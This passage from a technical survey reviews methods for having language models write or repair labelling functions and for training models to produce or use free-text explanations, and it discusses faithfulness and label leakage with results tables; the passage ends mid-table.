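Models trained on large amounts of code can write labelling functions without special training. In *ScriptoriumWS*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's Codex for this. They first presented the work in 2023, so the results come from an early code model. Their shortest prompt names the programming language, describes the task in a sentence, and gives the function's name, input and possible outputs. Longer prompts add background on the task, a person's rules of thumb, existing labelling functions or a few labelled examples.

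Of these, the rules of thumb are the closest to explanations. One rule is that spam comments on YouTube ask people to subscribe to a channel. Huang and colleagues based these rules on keywords in functions that experts had already written, so the experiment does not test explanations from ordinary annotators.

Given the shortest prompt, Codex wrote a function that labels a YouTube comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and as not spam otherwise. "I like this song" would count as spam. Given the rules of thumb, Codex wrote a function that looked for more sensible phrases, such as "my channel" and "please subscribe". It also added an unrequested condition that labels any comment shorter than ten characters as not spam.

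ScriptoriumWS does not filter out bad functions and relies on the step that combines the votes to handle their conflicts. Huang and colleagues compared the combined labels with those from the hand-written functions in WRENCH, a standard weak supervision benchmark. The table gives the average score over five ways of combining votes. Coverage, the percentage of examples that receive a label, is in brackets.

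| Dataset and measure | Hand-written functions | Shortest prompt | Prompt with rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, accuracy | 70.6 (87.6) | 60.0 (99.8) | 65.0 (98.5) |
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 69.6 (82.8) | 72.2 (99.1) | 64.8 (95.5) |
| YouTube spam, accuracy | 81.4 (89.3) | 72.7 (100) | 71.4 (100) |
| AG News topics, accuracy | 62.8 (69.1) | 51.0 (69.2) | 57.6 (66.7) |
| SMS spam, F1 | 11.5 (40.5) | 61.7 (100) | 52.7 (100) |
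| Spouse, F1 | 28.2 (25.8) | 32.5 (100) | 31.5 (47.0) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the generated functions cover far more data at comparable accuracy. "Comparable" seems too generous for IMDb, YouTube and AG News, where the shortest prompt loses around ten points. Adding human rules of thumb helped on IMDb and AG News but hurt on the other four datasets. Huang and colleagues find no pattern across the prompt types and call the result inconclusive.

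High coverage is also easy to get, since a function that returns "not spam" whenever it finds no keyword never abstains. On Spouse, the functions from the shortest prompt labelled every example, with an average accuracy of 80.7 per cent. If couples are as rare in Spouse as in BabbleLabble's test data, answering "not married" every time would be right for 92 per cent of pairs.

Huang and colleagues then kept the hand-written labels and used generated ones only for the examples the hand-written functions had skipped. With the shortest prompt, this improved the final classifier by at most four points on Yelp, SMS and Spouse, and made it slightly worse on the other three datasets.

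### Removing bad functions

BabbleLabble could check each function against the example its author was explaining. A function written from a task description has no such example, so checking it requires labelled data from another source.

*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes EXPONA, which needs a task description, a list of labels and a labelled sample of about 1.5 per cent of the data (18 examples for YouTube and 1,800 for AG News). GPT-4.1 writes up to 20 label functions from the description. EXPONA adds up to 40 small classifiers trained on the labelled sample, half using word frequencies and half using representations from the language model BERT. These classifiers abstain when their confidence is low. EXPONA then discards any function whose accuracy on the sample is less than 90 per cent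 of the accuracy of the best function of its type, applies a looser cut-off across all types, and generates replacements.

Lam and colleagues compared EXPONA with two systems in which a language model writes all the functions. Alchemist, which Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The ALCHEmist*, works from a task description. DataSculpt, by Guan, Chen and Koudas, also puts labelled examples in the prompt. Average coverage over eleven datasets was 98.9 per cent for EXPONA, 95.1 for Alchemist and 78.6 for DataSculpt. The table gives the F1 of the final classifier on six of these datasets. The first column gives the F1 of a small neural network trained only on the labelled sample.

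| Dataset | Labelled sample only | Alchemist | DataSculpt | EXPONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 71.3 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 87.0 |
| SMS | 96.2 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 97.6 |
| IMDb | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Yelp | 81.7 | 84.1 | 36.6 | 85.3 |
| AG News | 80.5 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 35.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

EXPONA does best, but training directly on the labelled sample (the first column) is a strong competitor. Over all eleven datasets, direct training beat DataSculpt on ten and Alchemist on seven. EXPONA's average lead over direct training is about four points, most of which comes from YouTube and a set of financial comments. *Weaker Than You Think* found the same problem with older weak supervision methods. Alchemist can work without labelled examples, so the comparison matters mainly to people who have some.

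EXPONA includes classifiers because functions written by language models are often as rigid as BabbleLabble's. Lam and colleagues cite a Yelp review complaining that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. No function from Alchemist or DataSculpt labelled it. The Alchemist function they examined looks for phrases such as "amazing" and "rude staff", and the review contains none. Several of EXPONA's functions correctly labelled it negative. So language models remove the need for the grammar, but covering unexpected wording still takes some kind of learned matching, as in NExT. The drawback is that up to two thirds of EXPONA's functions are classifiers, which nobody can read as rules.

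EXPONA's filter has a fairly small effect. On Massive, a dataset with 18 classes, a strict version of the filter raised the final classifier's F1 from 58.2 to 60.5. BabbleLabble's filters made a much bigger difference, probably because most of its candidates were misreadings. A language model usually writes code that does roughly what the prompt asks, even if the rule itself is poor.

### Repairing functions with a few labels

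A poor function can also be worth fixing. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, built a system called RuleCleaner that takes existing functions and up to 150 labelled examples. It first decides which votes to change. If r<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the vote of function j on example i, and r′<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the vote after repair, RuleCleaner minimises the number of changes,

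$$\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\{r_j(x_i) \neq r'_j(x_i)\}$$

while requiring that enough functions vote on each example, that enough of those votes are right, and that each function is right often enough. It then adds tests to each function until the function produces the chosen votes.

One function in Li and colleagues' Amazon review data returns "positive" whenever a review contains "star" or "stars". They show four reviews that it labels, two good ones that begin "five stars" and two bad ones that begin "one star". RuleCleaner searches for a word that separates the good reviews from the bad, using Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label in a group. For the four reviews together, this is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting them on "one" gives two groups with a single label each, so the impurity falls to 0. Splitting on "fine", which occurs in only one of the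 good reviews, leaves a mixed group of three and a weighted impurity of 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3. RuleCleaner therefore chooses "one", and the repaired function returns "negative" when a review contains both "one" and "star".

Repairs improved the combined labels on eight of nine datasets, both for functions written by a GPT-4 model and for functions from an earlier tool called Witan. Bad functions seem to hurt methods that estimate each function's reliability the most. Before repair, majority voting was 68.5 per cent accurate, while the three methods that estimate reliability scored between 53.8 and 61.9. After repair, all four scored between 67 and 70.

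Repair takes more labelling than the number of examples used. Li and colleagues chose the examples so that the original system was wrong on half of them, and finding such a set requires labelling a larger one first. The repaired functions also become harder to read. On AG News, the average function grew to about 16 nodes (tests and outcomes) with 20 labelled examples and to 28 with 40.

### Rules without code

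*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has people write the rules again, but by filling in a form instead of writing code or free text. The user collects phrases into named sets, such as "agree with" and "trust" under "support", and "not" under "negation". A rule assigns a label to a sequence of sets. If the rule for negation followed by support assigns "against", the sentence "I do not agree with Smith being president" gets that label for Smith. A language model suggests more phrases and proposes new rules in the same format. The user gives much the same information as BabbleLabble's annotators did, but the system has no free-text explanation to parse.

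DALL shows the user examples where the functions disagree, where they all abstain, or where a classifier trained on the current labels is unsure. The language model suggests a label and a reason, and the user then corrects the label or edits the rules. DALL does not discard functions automatically.

In a study with 36 participants in four groups of nine, one group used DALL, one labelled by hand, one coded functions for Snorkel, and one reused their DALL rules on a second task. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's final accuracy was similar to that of hand labelling and of GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and clearly better than Snorkel's. On 10,000 tweets, DALL was the quickest way to reach 85 per cent accuracy. All the participants had a background in computer science, so the results may not apply to people who cannot program. The team did not test DALL against WRENCH's hand-written functions.

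### Cues that no annotator named

When a system derives functions from data, it may pick up patterns that no person would offer as a reason. The "star" function is one example, since an annotator explaining a good review might mention "five stars" but probably not "star" alone. Witan proposes words that help separate the examples and has a person choose among the resulting functions, so human approval does not reliably catch such cues. In another case, a GPT-4 model given labelled text messages wrote a function that returns "not spam" for any message containing one of ten words. These include "call" and "message", which Li, Gilad and colleagues point out are common in spam.

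Labelled examples can expose these two functions because the functions are often wrong. A spurious cue that usually gives the right answer is harder to catch. In SNLI, "nobody" is so strongly associated with contradiction that a function relying on it would probably pass EXPONA's filter, and RuleCleaner would be unlikely to change it. Both systems test functions on examples from the same collection as the unlabelled data, where the cue also holds. RuleCleaner could even introduce a spurious cue, since it may add any word that happens to separate a few dozen examples.

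Li, Gilad and colleagues give "star" and "call" as illustrations but do not count how often such cases occur. The ScriptoriumWS, EXPONA and DALL experiments measured coverage, accuracy or time. These measures cannot distinguish a relevant cue from a spurious one that predicts the label reliably, so the experiments do not show whether functions derived from examples use spurious cues more often than functions translated from explanations. Annotators do not always prevent spurious cues either, as the original "husband" rule showed.

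### Labelling the data directly

A language model can also label every example itself. In the RuleCleaner experiments, GPT-4o did this without any labelled examples and was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets. The exception was ChemProt, where it scored 27.4 per cent and RuleCleaner scored 37.9. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was less accurate than RuleCleaner on most datasets and took 56 to 1,312 times as long. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

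Huang, Cao and colleagues report the opposite result, that Alchemist improved on direct labelling by an average of 12.9 per cent at about one five-hundredth of the cost. The two comparisons used different functions, and the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B shows how much the result depends on the labelling model.

Functions have a clearer advantage in cost, because direct labelling requires a model call for every new example, while a stored function can label any number without calling the model again. Lam and colleagues put EXPONA's cost at between $0.005 and $0.13 per 1,000 examples. GPT-4o's labels in the RuleCleaner experiments cost $254.42 in total, which Li, Gilad and colleagues call prohibitive. Labelling this way would be prohibitive for a company with millions of documents, but a team that would otherwise pay experts to label a few thousand might find it cheap. Functions can also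 run locally, which matters when the data is too sensitive to send to another company.

A function's code also has the advantage of being the procedure that produces its vote. Anyone who reads the YouTube function can see that "like" triggers the spam label, and can delete that line. A model that labels the comment directly can only generate an explanation, which may not reflect how it produced the label. The classifier trained on the functions' combined votes also lacks this advantage.

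## Training a model to write explanations with its answers

A self-rationalising model learns from training data that contains explanations to output a prediction and a free-text explanation together. The explanation is therefore a target in Hase and Bansal's scheme.

### The loss

When Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, they also trained a self-rationalising model on it. One part of the network turns the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the list to predict the label, and a decoder uses the same list to write the explanation one word at a time. Training minimises a loss with one term for the label and one for the explanation:

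$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log p(y \mid x) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(e_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}, y, x)$$

Here x is the pair of sentences, y is the correct label, and e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>T</sub> are the words of the human explanation. Each term is 0 if the network gives the right output a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms.

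The second term is much larger because it adds up a penalty for every word. Camburu and colleagues' model had a perplexity of 10.58 on the test explanations, an average penalty of ln 10.58, or about 2.4, per word. At that rate, the penalty for the 14-word explanation of the dinner pair would be about 33, while the penalty for giving the correct label a probability of 0.84 is only 0.17. The researchers tried nine values of α and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data.

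Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, fine-tuned T5 to write the label and the explanation as one string, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. They used T5's normal loss, which treats the label as more text to predict, so they didn't need the separate classifier or the weight. The model writes both parts if the input starts with the word "explain", and only the label otherwise. It can therefore train on data in which only some examples have explanations.

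Ross and colleagues trained their models on every example both with and without an explanation, because models trained only on examples with explanations did worse. They suspected that those models were fitting the explanations too closely.

### Which comes first

The probability of a label and an explanation together splits into two factors in either order:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,p(e \mid x, y) = p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, e)$$

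The two products are equal, but the order matters for a model that writes from left to right. If the label comes first, the explanation written after it cannot influence it, though training on explanations may still change the label indirectly, by changing parameters that both outputs share. If the explanation comes first, the model can use it when choosing the label, but can also use the input directly.

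A pipeline uses two separately trained models. One reads the input and writes an explanation, and the other reads the explanation and chooses a label. A single model can also learn two separate tasks, so that it writes either a label or an explanation on request.

| Design | The label can depend on | The explanation can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| One model, label first | input | input and label |
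| One model, explanation first | input and explanation | input |
| Pipeline of two models | explanation only | input |
| One model, separate tasks | input | input |

Some pipelines also let the second model read the input. Rajani and colleagues built one for CoS-E. The language model GPT wrote an explanation, and BERT read the question and the explanation before choosing an answer. They also trained a version of GPT that received the answer before writing. Its explanations were often identical to those of the first version, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. A reader would have trouble telling from these explanations whether the explanation or the answer came first.

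### Accuracy with and without explanations

Testing whether writing explanations helps a model choose labels requires training the same model with and without them. Camburu and colleagues did this with a recurrent network, and Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used the 220-million-parameter version of T5. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. In both pipelines, the second model did not see the original question or sentence pair, though for CoS-E it did see the answer options.

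| Dataset and model | Labels only | Label, then explanation | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, recurrent network | 84.01 | 83.96 | 81.71 |
| e-SNLI, T5 | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E first version, T5 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E second version, T5 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

Writing an explanation after the label barely lowered accuracy on e-SNLI but lowered it by four to six points on CoS-E. The pipeline did worse in every comparison, even though its T5 version had twice as many parameters. The e-SNLI comparison with T5 is weaker than it looks because the standard T5 models had already trained on all of SNLI before explanations were added, as Ross and colleagues point out. But the recurrent network had not trained on SNLI beforehand, and its accuracy did not improve either.

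Camburu and colleagues found some benefit when they reused the network's sentence encoder to supply features for ten other language tasks. The version trained with explanations was significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. A control network that learned to reproduce the two sentences, instead of writing an explanation, was significantly worse on six. So the content of the explanations seems to have mattered, not just the practice in writing text. When they tested the whole model on MultiNLI, an inference dataset with more varied text than SNLI, explanations raised accuracy only from 57.0 to 57.2 per cent.

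Rajani and colleagues reported a much larger gain. On the first version of CoS-E, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8 to 72.6 per cent when it could read explanations written by GPT, but some of the improvement may come from knowledge that GPT had and BERT lacked. On the harder second version, which has five answer options instead of three, GPT's explanations lowered accuracy from 56.7 to 55.7 per cent. Hase and Bansal's survey had found no gain from using explanations as targets, and in 2021 they concluded that methods of this kind had produced no sustained gains either.

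One of their suggestions is that a large language model may already know, or be able to infer, what a person would tell it about a task. In an experiment consistent with this, Narang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on all the e-SNLI labels but only 100 of the explanations. Accuracy stayed about the same as with all the explanations, and the model's explanations were still closer to the human ones than those of Camburu and colleagues' model, which had trained on more than half a million. On CoS-E, 100 explanations were enough to match the quality from the full set. If so few examples suffice, fine-tuning probably teaches the model what an explanation should look like more than it teaches the reasons themselves.

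### Explanations written by a larger model

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, got better results by changing both the source of the explanations and the form of training. They gave PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write an explanation and a label for each training input. They then trained a small T5 on two separate tasks, using one prefix to request a label and another to request an explanation. The loss is

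$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the explanation task. In use, the small model can output the label without writing anything else, so the explanations add no cost after training.

The comparison uses the same small model and labels throughout. In the single-sequence row, the model writes PaLM's explanation and then the label. ANLI is a harder inference dataset, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems.

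| Training, with accuracy in per cent | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Single sequence | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training on separate tasks improved accuracy on all four datasets, by six points on ANLI and by one to three on the others. With explanations from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the gain on ANLI was still 4.6 points, but the gain on SVAMP almost disappeared. Hsieh and colleagues also report that training on an eighth of the e-SNLI data with explanations gave better accuracy than training on all of it with only labels.

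The ANLI result is the most convincing. The e-SNLI gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the 2.6-point gap between this label-only baseline and the one Wiegreffe and colleagues obtained with a T5 of the same size. That gap may exist because the two groups started from different releases. The single-sequence models wrote the explanation before the label, so a poor explanation could lead to a wrong label. The comparison therefore does not show how a label-first model like WT5 would have done with PaLM's explanations.

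Separate tasks also weaken the connection between the label and the explanation. The small model writes its explanation without first writing a label, so the explanation can support a different label from the one the model predicts. The training data may even encourage this, because PaLM explained its own answers. Where PaLM's answer differed from the human label, its explanation would support its own answer unless someone had filtered that explanation out.

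### Explanations written by the model itself

A model can also produce its own training explanations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and repeated the following steps:

1. Give the model a few worked examples, and have it write an explanation and then an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the explanations that lead to the correct answer.
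3. For the questions it got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and have it write a new explanation. Keep this one too if it ends in the correct answer.
4. Delete the hints and fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept. Use the resulting model for the next round.

Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from questions it could not already answer. For example, a hint might mark "grocery cart" as the correct answer to a question about where people put grapes just before checking out. The model writes a reason for choosing the cart and later trains on that reason as though it had found the answer without the hint.

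On CommonsenseQA this procedure reached 72.5 per cent, 12.5 points above GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone and close to the 73.0 per cent of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. On sums of two numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, against 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working. In arithmetic, the model can clearly use the carried digits it writes out to produce its answer. The CommonsenseQA gain is harder to interpret, because a label-only T5 with less than a twentieth of the parameters did at least as well as the 60.0 per cent baseline. Still, the gain is large for the same model, and the model achieved it while writing its explanation before its answer, an order that had worked badly for smaller models trained on human explanations.

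*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the loss for STaR's fine-tuning step as the joint likelihood of the reasoning and the answer. It therefore splits into an explanation term and an answer term, like the loss for e-SNLI. The difference is in how STaR chooses its targets. Zelikman and colleagues show that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

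$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{e}_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

The expectation is over the explanations ê and answers ŷ that the model writes. An explanation with the correct answer gets full credit, whatever its content. On a question with five options, a model that wrote an irrelevant explanation and then guessed would pass this filter one time in five. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and describes it as an "accuracy-first" approach that often harms calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

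### Low loss with an unused reason

In the earlier case, where the hypothesis is "The family is sleeping", the annotator might have written, "The family cannot be playing in the tide and sleeping at the same time."

Two models that both write the label first could give the same explanation after choosing the label for different reasons. One predicts a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", then fills in the template "The family cannot be … and … at the same time" with an activity copied from each sentence. The other compares the two activities and predicts a contradiction because it finds that they exclude each other.

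Suppose both models give the correct label a probability of 0.97 and each of the explanation's 14 words a probability of 0.9. The label term is −ln 0.97, or 0.03, and the explanation term is −14 ln 0.9, or 1.48. With α at 0.6, the loss for both models is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 1.48, or about 0.61. Training on this pair therefore does not favor the scene model, even though the cue model did not use the tide to choose its label. Only pairs in which "sleeping" appears with another label can distinguish the two models, and there are fewer such pairs when the cue is stronger.

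The explanation term can even penalise faithful explanations. If the cue model generated "The hypothesis contains the word sleeping", it would describe its own decision accurately, but the loss would rise sharply because the annotator wrote different words. The annotator was explaining the true label and had no access to the model. Camburu and colleagues' decoder also received the correct label during training, but in use it receives the classifier's predicted label. When the classifier is wrong, the decoder has to generate a reason for an incorrect label after being trained only on reasons for correct ones.

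Sharing a network makes the answer and the explanation more likely to rely on the same features, but does not guarantee it. The list of numbers in Camburu and colleagues' model has 16,384 entries, which is enough room to record both the presence of "sleeping" and the details of the scene. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise argue that a large model could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without sharing information between the two tasks.

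Given a premise about someone about to bowl and a hypothesis about a person napping on a couch, WT5 predicted a contradiction and explained that a person "cannot be napping and getting ready to roll a bowling ball" at once. That is a good reason for the label, but the model could have predicted it from the word "napping" alone. Crowdworkers judged that 90 per cent of the large model's e-SNLI explanations supported its labels, compared with 78 per cent for the human explanations in the dataset. Both models in the imagined case would pass this test, because it checks only whether the explanation supports the label. Narang and colleagues warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

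Distillation and STaR do not ensure that a model's explanations name the features it uses. Hsieh and colleagues' small model learns to imitate PaLM's explanations instead of a person's. A STaR model writes its explanation before its answer, so it can use the explanation, but it can still work out the answer from the question alone. None of these losses rewards faithfulness directly, though some later methods do.

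### Explanations that pass on the label

A pipeline seems to solve this, because the second model receives only the explanation. Camburu and colleagues argued that a correct label from their pipeline therefore deserves more trust. The best version of the pipeline also wrote better explanations than their label-first model, scoring 64 per cent against 35 per cent in hand grading.

The first model may still choose a label before it writes its explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it must do so implicitly, since it cannot explain a label it hasn't chosen. For example, the word "sleeping" might lead it to choose "contradiction" and then write that the family cannot be playing in the tide and sleeping at the same time. The second model can answer "contradiction" from the words "cannot" and "at the same time", just as it would for a sentence about a family that cannot be eating soup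 and reading at the same time. The explanation has then passed on a label based on the word "sleeping", and neither model has used the fact about the tide.

Label leakage makes this easy. Wiegreffe and colleagues' second T5 recovered the correct label from the human explanations in e-SNLI 97.67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Camburu and colleagues' classifier had. The wording can reveal the label even when the explanation is nonsense. Given sentences about a doctor looking through medical manuals and a man eating a sandwich, one of Camburu and colleagues' models correctly predicted a contradiction, explaining that a person "can not be looking at a medical and a book at the same time". The graders gave this explanation no credit, but the label is obvious from the form of the sentence.

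Human explanations in CoS-E have the opposite problem. They often leave out something the second model needs. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A model that sees only this and the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" has to guess what the question was. When Wiegreffe and colleagues let the second model read the question as well, its accuracy with human explanations rose from 84.84 to 90.42 per cent on the first version of CoS-E and from 68.63 to 80.84 per cent on the second. But the second model can then answer without using the explanation, so the pipeline no longer provides the guarantee that motivated it.

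### Two tests of association

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore returned to joint models and looked for evidence that the label and explanation at least depend on each other or on the same parts of the input. On e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, they tested T5 models that write the label before the explanation.

Both tests need a measure of how good an explanation is. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a separate model that predicts the correct label, and measured how much its accuracy changes when the explanation is added to the input. Human explanations raised accuracy by 21 points on the first version of CoS-E, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6. A low score can mean the explanation is poor or that it supports a wrong label well.

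*Robustness equivalence* tests whether noise damages the label and the explanation together. T5 represents each input word as a list of numbers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to these numbers, increasing its variance in steps. If the label changed while the explanation stayed sound, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected. On the first version of CoS-E, neither label accuracy nor explanation quality fell much until the variance reached about 15. Accuracy then fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible reason at 15, but at 20 it gave no usable answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets showed a similar pattern.

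This is fairly weak evidence of a connection. At high noise levels the model often stopped producing text in the required format, and Wiegreffe and colleagues counted the label as wrong whenever they could not separate it from the explanation. A model that used different features for its label and its explanation would also fail at both once noise made the whole input unreadable.

*Feature importance agreement* asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. It uses attribution, a numerical score for how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. For input word i, represented by the list of numbers x<sup>(i)</sup>, the score is

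$$a_i = \sum_{k} \big\lVert \nabla_{x^{(i)}}\, \ell^{(k)} \big\rVert_1$$

where ℓ<sup>(k)</sup> is the model's raw score for the k-th piece of text it wrote. The gradient measures how much ℓ<sup>(k)</sup> would change if x<sup>(i)</sup> changed slightly, and the bars add up the sizes of its entries. Summing over the pieces that make up the label gives each word's importance for the label, and summing over the explanation gives its importance for the explanation.

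Wiegreffe and colleagues then hid the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of words most important for the label, retrained the model on the altered data, and measured the quality of its explanations. They also hid the words most important for the explanation and measured label accuracy. On all three datasets, hiding these words reduced explanation quality and label accuracy more than hiding the same number of random words. Hiding words chosen for the explanation hurt label accuracy less than hiding words chosen for the label, so the two sets of important words overlapped only partly. Comparison with random words is also a weak test, since many random words, such as "the" and "is", matter little for either the label or the explanation.

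Wiegreffe and colleagues describe association between labels and explanations as a necessary property of faithful explanations, and their tests as a sanity check. An explanation that depended on features with no bearing on the label could not describe how the model chose that label. But association can also arise when the explanation is made up after the label is chosen. In a label-first model, the explanation follows from the label, so anything that changes the label is likely to change the explanation too.

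The cue model would probably pass both tests. Heavy noise would hide the word "sleeping" along with the details of the scene, so the label and the explanation would both fail. "Sleeping" would also rank as important for both outputs, because it triggers the label and the template copies it into the explanation, so hiding it would damage them both. One could distinguish the cue model from the scene model by changing the premise to put the family in bed and checking whether the label changes.

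## Giving explanations to a model as input

A model can also read human-written explanations and use them to choose its answer. A test shows little about the model if it supplies the explanation for the example the model has to label, which is the obvious one to supply.

### Explanations that contain the answer

The annotator who explained the dinner pair already knew its label, and the wording of the explanation reveals the label. If a model reads that explanation and answers correctly, the result shows only that the annotator knew the label. Hase and Bansal warn that researchers can mistake the benefit of human labelling for better modelling.

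Any gain would also disappear in practice, because a new pair has no label, and a person who can explain its label already knows it. Hase and Bansal make an exception for interactive systems, where a person is watching anyway. Training on examples with their own explanations causes a related problem, because the model can learn to infer labels from explanations that new examples don't have. The methods below instead supply explanations that people or models wrote for the task as a whole or for other examples.

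### One set of explanations for every input

In *ExpBERT*, Murty, Koh and Liang (2020) wrote a single set of explanations for each task and compared every input with all of them. They sampled 50 training examples per label and explained why the labels were right, for example that two people went on a honeymoon. Each explanation has slots for the two names in a new sentence. They wrote 40 explanations for Spouse, 28 for Disease and 128 for TACRED, taking a minute or less for each.

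ExpBERT treats each comparison as natural language inference. The input sentence x is the premise, an explanation e<sub>j</sub> is the hypothesis, and a copy of BERT already trained on MultiNLI turns the pair into a list of 768 numbers, I(x, e<sub>j</sub>). The lists for all n explanations are then joined:

$$v(x) = [\,I(x, e_1),\, I(x, e_2),\, \dots,\, I(x, e_n)\,]$$

For Spouse this gives 40 × 768 = 30,720 numbers. A small classifier takes these numbers as input, along with similar lists made by comparing the sentence with a description of each possible relation. Training adjusts only this classifier, not BERT.

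The table gives F1 scores for ExpBERT and several variants.

| Information added for the classifier | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| The explanations, read by BabbleLabble's parser | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| Probability that each explanation follows from the sentence | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Full lists of numbers (ExpBERT) | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| Full lists, with random words in the explanations | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |

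The parser can make little use of a statement about honeymoons, while BERT can at least compare it with the sentence. On Spouse, a model given 40 explanations and about 2,000 labelled examples performed as well as one given 22,000 labelled examples and no explanations.

If ExpBERT worked by checking whether each explanation is true of the sentence, the probabilities should provide most of the benefit. They provide only about half of it on Spouse, a fifth on TACRED and none on Disease. This may be because BERT's probabilities are poor, or because the full lists help for reasons unrelated to what the explanations mean.

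Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, followed this up by randomly replacing words in the explanations, so that "honeymoon" might become "frog". With BERT frozen, replacing every word made almost no difference on Disease. This conflicts with the original control, in which random words did no better than no explanations. In both studies, random words helped on Spouse, but less than real explanations did.

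Cui and Chen then trained BERT along with the classifier, which is the more usual practice. Real explanations now gave small gains on Spouse and TACRED and none on Disease, and they no longer reduced the amount of labelled data needed. Completely random words did about as well on all three datasets. Cui and Chen also replaced the explanations with four meaningless tokens between the two names and adjusted the numbers that represent those tokens during training. This method scored 1.15 points higher than ExpBERT on average and trained 20 to 30 times faster.

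They conclude that explanations help mainly by giving the model extra context, and that their content matters little. That fits the results with a trainable BERT, but it fits the Spouse results with a frozen BERT less well, since real explanations beat random words by seven points in the original control. A gain over a model without explanations does not by itself show that the content of the explanations helped.

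### Patches that apply under a condition

ExpBERT compares every explanation with every input, even when most of the explanations are irrelevant. The system in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) first decides whether a statement applies to an input. A developer who finds a fault in a trained model writes a patch of the form "if c, then q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This patch should affect "The tacos were the bomb" but not "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

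One part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability g(x, c) that condition c holds for input x. Another part, the interpreter, predicts a label from the input and the consequence q. If f(x) is the original prediction and I(x, q) is the interpreter's, the new prediction is

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\, I(x,q) + [1 - g(x,c)]\, f(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives the taco sentence a 0.2 probability of being positive. If the gate outputs 0.9 and the interpreter 0.95, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.88. For the sentence about the authorities, a gate value near 0 would leave the prediction almost unchanged. When there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value.

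Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial sentences and patches made from templates. A model could easily fit such data without reading the patches, by learning that "greasy" is always bad. They therefore replaced key words with invented ones such as "wug", whose meaning changed between examples and was given only in the patch. They also made the label independent of the patch's consequence, so the model could not answer from the patch alone. Without the invented words, accuracy on tests that depend on the patch's consequence fell from 70.6 to 55.6 per cent.

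They compared patches with search-and-replace rules and with putting the patch in front of the input. The first two columns give accuracy on restaurant reviews that use words such as "bomb" as slang, and on 67 sentences that use the same words literally. The last column gives F1 on a new set of sentences about married couples.

| Method | Slang | Literal use | Couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
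| Search-and-replace rules | 91.9 | 88.1 | 61.0 |
| Patch placed before the input | 85.2 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
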